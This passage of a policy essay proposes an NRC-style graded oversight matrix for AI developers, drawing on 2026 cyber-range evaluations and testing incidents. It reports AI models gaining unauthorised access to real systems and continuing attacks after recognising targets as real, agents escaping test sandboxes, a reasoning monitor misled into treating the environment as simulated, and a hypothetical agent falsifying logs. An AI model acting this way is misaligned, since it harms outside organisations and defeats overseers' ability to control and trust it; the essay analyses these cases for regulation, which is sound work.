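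In December 2026 AISI published a test that comes close to the second condition. It built Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional research company, with realistic defences and no deliberately planted way in. The models received a goal and no further guidance, and AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Both Astra models took control of the target part of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and cost $429 and took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

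The change was fast. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier simulated attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the network in that earlier test as small and weakly defended.

These are strong results about capability, but most of what determines risk lay outside the test:

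| Part of the risk | What the Zero Energy test shows |
|---|---|
| Can the model carry out the attack by itself? | Yes, on this network |
| Can attackers use the model without its safeguards? | Nothing, because AISI switched the safeguards off |
| Would defenders notice and stop the attack? | Little, because no person or AI system was responding to alarms |
| Are real networks as vulnerable? | Unclear, because the network was small and had no cloud services, and a setup error gave the models more access than AISI intended |
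| How many people would try, and how much damage would they do? | Nothing |

Some of the gaps could mean that the results understate the danger. AISI noted that the models might do better with larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide, and it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

Suppose two developers have models that both solve Zero Energy every time. One keeps the weights under tight security, blocks most requests for attacks and watches for misuse. The other lets anyone download the weights, so its model poses a greater risk despite the identical score. If the first developer's safeguards then fail for a week, its risk rises but its score stays the same. A capability score therefore cannot play the role that ΔCDF plays for reactors, because it does not change when a developer manages risk badly.

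Murray and colleagues make a related criticism of the frameworks, arguing that a developer measuring only capability cannot show how much its safeguards reduce the risk or whether they are enough.

Capability is also hard to capture in one score. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested the model on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "Elite" ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 14%, 15% and 17% on the first three levels, so its scores did not fall as the rated difficulty rose. Results also varied between evaluators. Astra solved none of Irregular's hardest challenges but succeeded in every completed run on another evaluator's hardest network. If a regulator set colour thresholds on such scores, the resulting rating would depend as much on the choice of test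 as on the model.

Capability thresholds remain useful for deciding how much protection a model needs. Like the amount of radioactive material in a reactor, a model's capability indicates how much harm could follow if the protection failed. Evaluators can measure capability before release and repeat the test. A developer should receive a finding if it crosses a threshold without the protection it promised, but not for crossing the threshold alone, since building a capable model breaks no rule.

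### Scales that use rules instead of estimates

The NRC rates findings about emergency plans by which function would fail and for how long. This is a better model for AI than risk estimates, because an inspector can check whether a function works even when nobody can calculate how much its failure adds to the risk.

Other fields already use simple rules to decide which events matter. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) points out that the NRC requires reports of many events that never came close to causing harm. In one 2024 case, a utility reported that a plant's secondary containment had not worked for eight hours. The US National Institutes of Health count any escape of an organism from its containment, such as a spill, even if nobody was likely to fall ill. The indicator for containment failures suggested in the previous section follows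 the same principle.

Judging how serious such an event was requires further rules. *Designing escalation criteria* cites the EU's rules for banks and other financial firms, which set numerical thresholds for serious IT incidents and count incidents with the same root cause together. Counting them together would stop an AI developer from presenting one large failing as several small ones.

Some proposals for AI depend on facts that are much harder to establish. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) ties severity classes to measures such as isolating a system or shutting down networks. The measures also depend on whether an AI system deliberately undermined human control or control failed by accident. That difference may matter greatly in a crisis, but investigators have to judge the model's intentions to establish it, and they may get this wrong at first.

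Severity scales have well-known weaknesses. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) criticises the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs from 1 to 7, with each level meant to represent roughly ten times the radiation release of the level below. The 2011 Fukushima accident would have needed a score of 10.6 to fit the pattern of other events. The paper compares the scale to the Mercalli earthquake scale, which relied on what people felt and saw, and which the physically based Richter scale later replaced.

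AI is a harder case than nuclear power because nuclear experts could replace a coarse scale with one based on measured radiation, and no equivalent quantity exists for a badly secured AI model. A coarse scale is less of a problem if it is used only to choose among a few levels of attention, because four colours are enough for that. Rating results alone would be a more serious mistake, since a near miss scores close to zero on a scale of deaths and dollars, however poor the work behind it.

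### A worked case: tests that reached real systems

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but in each case a misconfiguration in a test environment built by an outside partner had left the connection open. The models were running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on released models, which is normal in such tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a further incident, which AISI reported in August, differs from these four because the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

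Anthropic found the first three incidents by reviewing about 141,000 records of test runs after OpenAI disclosed its own breach. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, Anthropic encouraged other developers to do the same. Its review missed some records, and it found the fourth incident, from January, while preparing material for the outside investigator METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

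All the facts above come from the company. METR has agreed to investigate, with wide access to records and staff, but a regulator rating the case in September would have had to rely mainly on the company's account.

**What was the deficiency?** Anthropic ran models without safeguards in an environment whose isolation it had not adequately checked. The access to real systems resulted directly from this deficiency. The deficiency is still Anthropic's even though the partner built the environment, just as Entergy remained responsible for the lifting rig that its contractor supplied at Arkansas Nuclear One.

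**Did Anthropic break a standard that it could have met?** Anthropic intended the environments to be isolated and told its models that they were. Testing whether a computer can reach the internet is simple, so the company could reasonably have found the fault. It is less clear whether Anthropic had formally promised to check, so the rest of this example assumes that the common minimum standard suggested earlier, an independent check of each sandbox, was in force.

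The scale below is invented. It rates how serious a finding is for only one function, keeping dangerous tests away from real systems. As in emergency planning, the rater assumes that a model will use any opening it has.

| Colour | Condition |
|---|---|
| Green | The test environment had a gap, but a separate barrier would have kept the model away from outside systems |
| White | A model could reach outside systems for 30 days or less in total |
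| Yellow | A model could reach outside systems for more than 30 days in total |
| Red | As for Yellow, with a model above the developer's highest threshold for cyber capability |

The rating drops by one colour if staff would have noticed and cut the connection within an hour. Anthropic gets no such credit, because each of the seven runs involved lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Green is also impossible, since the models did reach outside systems. Two reasonable raters could still disagree about the colour:

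| Way of counting the exposure | Time | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| The seven runs in which a model gained access | About 3 to 10 days | White |
| From the January incident to the disclosure in July | About six months | Yellow |
| All runs in open environments, including those where nothing happened | Unknown to outsiders | Probably Yellow |

The last method, which counts only the time a model was running with the connection open, is the fairest, because the danger existed throughout that time, whether or not the model used the connection. A hundred runs of ten hours would come to 42 days. The NRC counts the whole period in which a pump could not do its job, which supports using the full six months, but a plant may need its pump at any moment, while a sandbox is needed only when a model is running in it. Only Anthropic has the records to make the count, so the rule would have to require developers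 to keep them. Whether Yellow became Red would then depend on how the company had classified each model's capability.

A rater might also give credit for the models' own restraint. One of them, an internal research model, stopped once it identified its target as real, but when Anthropic reran parts of that case, the model continued the attack in most of the repeats. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Even if those rates held in real conditions, the newer models' lower rate would reduce the risk by only about two-thirds, which would often leave the colour unchanged on a scale with tenfold bands.

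Raters would differ most on whether the models' behaviour deserves its own finding. In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly described their surroundings as simulated. In September it concluded that the models had also shown misalignment, because they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued the task recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. A regulator that issued its rating in August would have relied on an explanation that Anthropic dropped a few weeks later.

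One rater could treat the behaviour as an equipment failure, like a pump that fails despite proper maintenance, and give it no colour. Anthropic found no single cause in its training, and its pre-release tests had not predicted behaviour this serious. Another rater could reply that Anthropic had described milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier models and should have tested for more serious forms. Anthropic acknowledges that it had never run a test with the same mix of realistic and artificial clues and no permitted solution.

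The second rater has the better argument about foresight but no standard to apply, because no rule sets which behaviours a developer must test for or how often a model may act recklessly. Anthropic published its own colour table, which grades three models on three behaviours from green to red, but it calls the grades subjective. They describe how worrying each model's conduct was, and another expert could not derive the same colours from a written rule.

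The late discovery could be a separate finding, since weak monitoring and a badly configured sandbox have different direct causes. The fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic has since introduced live monitors that, in its tests, reliably catch such behaviour. Another new type of monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious case because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A regulator rating monitoring would therefore have to test whether monitors work when a model is mistaken or misleading, not just check that they are running.

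### Which findings a regulator could rate now

The case suggests that a regulator can already rate the failure of a specific control the developer was supposed to have, but cannot yet rate how dangerous a model's tendencies are or how much one failing adds to the chance of a catastrophe.

| Finding | Could a regulator rate it now? | What the colour would depend on |
|---|---|---|
| A promised test or report is missing | Yes | What decision the developer made without it, and for how long |
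| A sandbox, activity log or access control fails | Yes | The function lost, the running time affected and any working backup |
| Staff overlook an incident or respond late | Yes | Time to notice and time to stop it |
| A safeguard on a released model has a repeatable weakness | Roughly | The kind of help it gives, how easily users could find it and how long it lasted |
| Weights are poorly protected | Roughly | How easily a thief could exploit the gap and which other defences remained |
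| The developer underestimates a model's capability | Only if it skipped or weakened a required test | The quality of the test, since the true capability may stay unknown |
| A model behaves dangerously although the developer followed every rule | No | No agreed standard exists |
| The total risk from a developer's models | No | Competent estimates differ too much |

The two rows marked "roughly" resemble the NRC's security findings, where nobody can estimate how many people would attack. Inspectors could probably tell a trivial weakness from a severe one, but they would disagree about many cases in between.

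A Red finding on the constructed scale depends on the developer's own capability threshold, so a developer that sets a higher threshold would be less likely to receive a Red for the same failing. The regulator should set that threshold itself. Until it can, it could assign colours up to Yellow by rule and require a panel to give written reasons for any Red.

Before any of these colours count, the regulator should have several inspectors separately rate the same past cases, then compare the results. *Designing escalation criteria* tests proposed triggers against real AI incidents to see whether they catch the intended events, and says it is the first work to do so. With only a handful of developers to oversee, an AI regulator could not rely on disagreements averaging out over many cases. If inspectors split between White and Yellow on the 2026 testing incidents because they count exposure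 differently, the regulator can fix the rule. If they disagree about what a model was trying to do, the regulator should leave that question out of the colour and publish the evidence on it alongside the rating.

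## Deciding in advance how a regulator responds to an AI developer

The NRC can set its responses in advance because it has the power to carry out all of them, from an additional inspection to a shutdown order. A matrix for AI developers would need a legal power behind each response, triggers that both the regulator and the developer can check, and criteria for returning to normal oversight.

### What authorities can impose in late 2026

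The European Commission has the widest powers. According to 高, it can demand documents under Article 91 of the AI Act, evaluate models under Article 92, order corrective measures under Article 93 and impose fines under Article 101. It can also require a provider to take a model off the market. Article 93 also lets the Commission make a provider's own commitments binding, much like the NRC's confirmatory action letters.

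California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The US federal government relies mostly on agreements. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government 30 days to review new models before release, but does not require licensing (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). In October the administration began requiring all AI companies to report and fix security incidents, but it did not specify penalties for noncompliance (AiSeek 2026, *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules*). In December six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors by the end of the year and set minimum internal standards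 by the end of January. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Authority | Information | Fine | Restricting or withdrawing a model | Stopping training or internal tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | On demand | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes | Unclear |
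| California | By subpoena | Up to $1 million per violation of SB 53 | Through a court | Through a court |
| US federal government | Security incident reports mandatory since October 2026; otherwise mostly by agreement | None specified | By agreement | By agreement |

The EU figures come from Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, while $1 million is 26 minutes of turnover.

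So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter from three civil society groups urging the EU to use all its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

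The range of responses is wide, but the AI Act leaves the Commission to choose among them case by case, so a developer cannot tell which response a given failing would bring. There are also few steps between a fine and a halt. For plants in Columns 2 and 3 of its matrix, the NRC normally imposes neither and instead sends more inspectors. An AI authority that cannot inspect a developer's offices or question its staff lacks the most useful response to a moderately serious failing. It may then let the failing pass, or threaten a sanction so severe that nobody expects it to follow through.

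### What would trigger action under current proposals

Several American proposals would give the federal government power to block models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER, that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department. *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a narrower bill from July, and *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) covers a Senate bill from September that relies on daily fines.

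In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for regulating advanced AI. In October, the company was circulating its own confidential draft bill in Congress, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

| Proposal | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Missing reports, an inadequate outside evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Fines, a ban on further releases, or limits on models already in use |
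| Anthropic's draft bill | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Blocking a model's release or use |
| July "kill switch" bill | Certain emergencies | An order to shut down a model |
| Schatz–Warner bill | A violation of its rules | Up to $250,000 per violation per day |
| SAFE | Failure to meet government standards, or unacceptable danger | Blocking a release, limits on the growth of capabilities, emergency halts |
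| MONITOR | Any planned release of an advanced model | Refusing approval |
| FRONTIER | A dangerous model | Blocking the model |

Most of these proposals base the level of oversight on how dangerous a model is, whereas the NRC's matrix bases it on how well the licensee performs. A regulator needs to consider both, because how careful a developer is doesn't determine how dangerous its models are. Only Anthropic's framework does much to grade oversight by performance, since its fines would grow with repeated violations and with the developer's revenue.

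Three of the framework's four triggers concern missing or poor evidence, which an agency could verify fairly easily. The fourth requires the developer's own assessment or an outside evaluator to find a significant risk. In one version, the agency could not act on its own assessment, which protects developers from arbitrary decisions but leaves the agency unable to act if the evaluator is wrong. Anthropic had reason to worry about such decisions. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* points out that the company was fighting the Pentagon in court at the time over being blacklisted as a supply-chain risk.

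A company spokesperson said the draft bill represents the framework's proposals, but its reported trigger is an imminent risk, a higher bar than the framework's significant risk. A badly secured sandbox would almost never meet that test until a model had already escaped from it.

SAFE comes closest to the NRC's approach because it would place government evaluators inside the companies, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of SAFE, apart from the emergency powers, would take effect only after 18 months. Emergency powers also need clear triggers, as Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues about recent federal and Californian proposals, none of which is law.

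### A constructed matrix

The matrix below is invented. It uses the colours and the six areas of oversight from the two previous sections, and assumes that inspectors have access to the developer's offices, staff and records.

| Column | Entry | Inspection | Required action | Exit test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Routine | Only Green findings open | A basic programme in all six areas | Correct faults | None |
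| 2. Targeted | One or two Whites | The failed control, and similar controls elsewhere | Explain the cause and repair it within 30 days | The repair passes one unannounced test |
| 3. Restricted | Three Whites or one Yellow | The whole area, including staffing and management | Suspend or limit the activity that the failed control should have made safe | The repair passes two unannounced tests at least a month apart |
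| 4. Halted | Two Yellows, one Red, or defiance of a restriction | All six areas, including safety culture | No new releases or larger training runs; limits on existing models where a finding concerns them | The developer meets written commitments, and the regulator lifts the limits in stages |

Three further rules go with it:

- **Interim measures.** The regulator can limit a specific activity as soon as it has good evidence of a serious fault. The limit lasts 14 days, and the regulator can renew it once. It must issue a final rating within 30 days.
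- **Credit.** A White finding does not count if the developer found the fault itself and reported it within three days. Each area gets one such credit a year, and a fault that reached outside systems gets none.
- **Concealment.** The regulator handles deliberate concealment separately, with fines that depend on revenue.

This matrix adds up Whites, which the NRC's has not done since May 2026. The NRC could argue that each White has its own measured significance, but most AI findings would have no risk figure. An AI developer's controls are also likely to fail together, since a model that can escape a sandbox may also get past the monitor.

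### A year at an imaginary developer

Company X is an invented developer with several released models. It plans to release another on 1 September.

| Date | Event | Findings that count | Column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Staff find that some internal agents ran for nine days without a working monitor. They report it the next day, and the regulator rates it White. | None, because of the credit | 1 |
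| 20 March | The regulator issues a White because staff took four days to notice a planted attempt to copy model weights. | One White | 2 |
| 14 May | Staff catch another planted attempt within hours. | None | 1 |
| 10 June | Outside testers report a trick that always gets prohibited help with cyberattacks. The regulator limits such requests to verified users. | None yet | 1, with an interim measure |
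| 1 July | The company has closed the gap, and the final rating is White. | One White | 2 |
| 18 August | An inspector finds a test environment with an open internet connection. The regulator suspends all tests of models without safeguards. | One White | 2, with an interim measure |
| 15 September | Records show that models ran there for 44 days in total. The final rating is Yellow. | One White, one Yellow | 3 |
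| 6 October | Inspectors learn that a manager left three other open environments out of the company's report. | The same, plus a concealment case | 3 |
| 11 December | The company has passed the exit tests for both findings. | None | 1 |

The August suspension also threatens the September release, because the company has promised to test the new model's cyber abilities before release and can no longer run those tests itself. The company instead runs them at a government institute and releases the model on 26 September. Without that alternative, the suspension would prevent the tests that show how dangerous a model is.

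If the regulator had rated the June trick Yellow, Company X would have had two open Yellows in September, which would have moved it to Column 4 and stopped its releases. But inspectors can judge the severity of a safeguard weakness only roughly, so a review panel should confirm any halt that depends on such a rating. This would make the matrix a little less predictable where the stakes are highest.

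No authority could apply this whole matrix today. The European Commission has part of the inspection power that Column 2 requires and can restrict models on the European market, but its power over internal tests and training is unclear.

### A company, a model or a site

The NRC rates each reactor, which stays in one place for decades, whereas an AI model may run in many data centres at once and be replaced within months. Some controls are specific to one model, such as the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Others, such as the security team and the sandboxes, serve all of the company's models.

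The constructed matrix therefore rates the company but applies restrictions to a model or an activity. If each model were rated separately, a developer could escape a bad record by releasing a new one. For the same reason, a restriction has to carry over to any new model that relies on the faulty control.

This is somewhat unfair to large companies, because a developer with ten models has more chances to collect three Whites than a developer with one. Counting faults with the same cause as one finding only partly solves the problem.

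### Models that change faster than ratings

If the NRC's 255-day goal applied to the August finding, Company X could have waited until 30 April for its final rating. By then, the company might have replaced the model involved. The NRC sent inspectors to Arkansas Nuclear One before issuing ratings, but its matrix doesn't specify a response to a preliminary colour.

Interim measures deal with most of this problem. Anthropic's framework includes a similar idea for imminent catastrophic risks, temporary remedies that lapse after a set period unless a court upholds them. The measures should be narrow and short because early evidence can be wrong, as Anthropic's first explanation of its 2026 testing incidents was. A 30-day limit on ratings is realistic only for findings about a specific failed control, where inspectors mainly have to establish what failed and for how long.

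### Too few companies to learn from

Only six companies signed the White House accord, while the NRC oversees 95 reactors. If each of six developers had an independent 20% chance of a White finding in a given year, the chance that none of them got one would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%. A year without findings would therefore be weak evidence that the industry had improved.

The regulator would therefore have to define its thresholds by the function that failed, and test them on past incidents at any developer. It should also publish its reasons for every decision, since each would be a large part of the record for the next. Even so, it might take many years to learn whether companies in Column 2 are more likely to have a serious failure than those in Column 1.

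### Harm that a later response cannot undo

Graded escalation assumes there is time to correct declining performance. This is true for many faults at an AI developer, but not after someone has stolen a model's weights or the company has published them. A Column 4 response would then prevent another mistake, but it would not reverse the theft or release.

Even a well-designed matrix would start too late for the worst cases unless the regulator also checks before the irreversible step. The NRC does this through licensing, so its matrix governs reactors that the agency has already judged safe enough to operate. An AI matrix would need similar checkpoints before a company publishes weights, releases a much more capable model or starts using one internally. MONITOR would require approval before release, and SAFE would require tests before either internal or external use.

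### Competition and secrecy

A halted AI developer may lose its lead to a rival within months. A regulator will know this and may hesitate to use Column 4, especially if the rival is in a country with weaker rules. Common triggers reduce this problem among companies under the same regulator, because each knows that the others would face the same halt. They don't constrain foreign developers unless those developers want to sell in the regulator's market, as many do in the EU.

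Publishing a finding can also show attackers where a weakness is, or reveal a company's plans to its competitors. The regulator could publish the finding's colour, area and date immediately, and the details after the repair. Some security details would have to stay secret for longer, which would make it harder for outsiders to check that similar companies get similar treatment.

### Pressure to relax the thresholds

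The NRC loosened its matrix in 2026 after years in which few plants reached the higher columns. AI regulation is younger and faces stronger commercial pressure. President Trump postponed the June executive order and then signed a narrower version. Mitchell writes that the delay reportedly followed calls from the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives.

As one protection, the regulator could rerun past cases under any proposed rule and publish which companies would have been in a different column. Rerunning Pilgrim's case, for example, shows how much milder the NRC's response would be under the 2026 rules. The regulator should also keep the old rules for open findings, so that a company in trouble gains nothing by lobbying for weaker ones. A legislature could still weaken oversight, but these two measures would make the consequences visible.

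### A trigger that a company set for itself

The best-known fixed trigger in AI was voluntary. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to stop developing and deploying its models, until it could put adequate protections in place, if they were about to reach a dangerous level of capability without them. In February 2026 the company replaced that commitment with more flexible ones.

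Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The capability levels were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models are available before such trials end. Governments had also acted slowly, and some of the protections planned for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve.

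Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still contains conditions for a delay, all of which apply only to "highly capable" models:

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Delay as needed until its own measures are at least as good |
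| A close competitor has weak safety measures | No commitment to delay, though the company says it would strongly consider a pause |

The third row, inferred from what the policy leaves out, may well be the most likely situation. The company argues that if a careful developer paused, the least careful ones could be left to set the pace. That is a serious argument, but it also means that the commitment weakens as competition increases.

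Anthropic also revised its definition of "highly capable" in April and again in July, when it acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think the company broke its commitments. Anthropic changed the policy openly and says the situation it feared had not yet arisen. But outsiders can't rely much on a promise that a company can withdraw before it becomes expensive to keep.

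Anthropic says its old policy still pushed it to develop better filters against help with biological and chemical weapons, and other developers adopted similar policies within months. A public trigger would keep these benefits and solve the problem of acting alone, because it would bind competitors too. But it would not make capability easier to measure, so the constructed matrix ties the regulator's response to failed controls, such as an open sandbox, and uses capability thresholds to determine which controls a model needs.

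### Suing after the event

California took the opposite approach in November 2026, when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack without first setting a specific trigger. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and, weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped from their test environment. It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The broader allegations remain unproved.

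A lawsuit can address conduct that nobody thought to regulate. The state's emergency office had concluded that the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, yet the attorney general could still act. A court can also tailor its order to the case, and the litigation may reveal evidence that the company would not publish voluntarily.

But the suit came about four months after the attack, and a judgment could take years. The suit also gives other developers little guidance, because they cannot tell which of their practices a court would call a nuisance. Since the state uses OpenAI's public assurances against it, company lawyers may advise making fewer.

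If OpenAI had reported the first escape or an inspector had noticed it, the regulator could have used the constructed matrix to temporarily stop tests without safeguards, possibly before the attack. More than 80 losses of control would also have been hard to overlook, even if many had the same cause. Litigation is still necessary to compensate victims and punish deception, but it is a poor way to decide how closely to watch a company next month.

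### Credit for reporting and penalties for hiding

The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with mostly public material and a few dozen redacted messages. A matrix that depends on companies' records has to leave companies better off if they are honest.

Suppose a Yellow finding would cost a developer $40 million in delays, and the regulator has a 25% chance of discovering the fault if the company hides it. A company caught hiding the fault would bear the cost of the delays plus a fine for concealment. Reporting it is cheaper on average only if that fine exceeds $120 million, because 0.25 × ($40 million + $120 million) = $40 million. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too low, while the EU's 3% of turnover would be enough for any developer with a turnover above $4 billion.

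The fine needed falls as the chance of discovery rises. If whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery to 50%, a fine of just over $40 million would be enough. 高 reports that the EU has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers. Anthropic's framework would ban retaliation against employees who report in good faith.

Credit for self-reporting should not erase serious faults. Anthropic found its first three testing incidents by searching its own records, which a regulator should encourage. But models had reached other organisations' systems, so the company needed closer inspection regardless of who found the problem. Self-reporting could therefore reduce the fine, which reflects blame, without changing the column, which reflects how much checking the company needs.

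The regulator also has to distinguish concealment from failure to notice. Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, which suggests weak record-keeping rather than dishonesty. If a manager deletes logs, the regulator should fine the company and rate the original fault by assuming the worst about what the missing records showed. If an AI agent falsified the logs and nobody at the company knew, there is no one to punish for lying, and the regulator should record the fault as an ordinary finding about monitoring.
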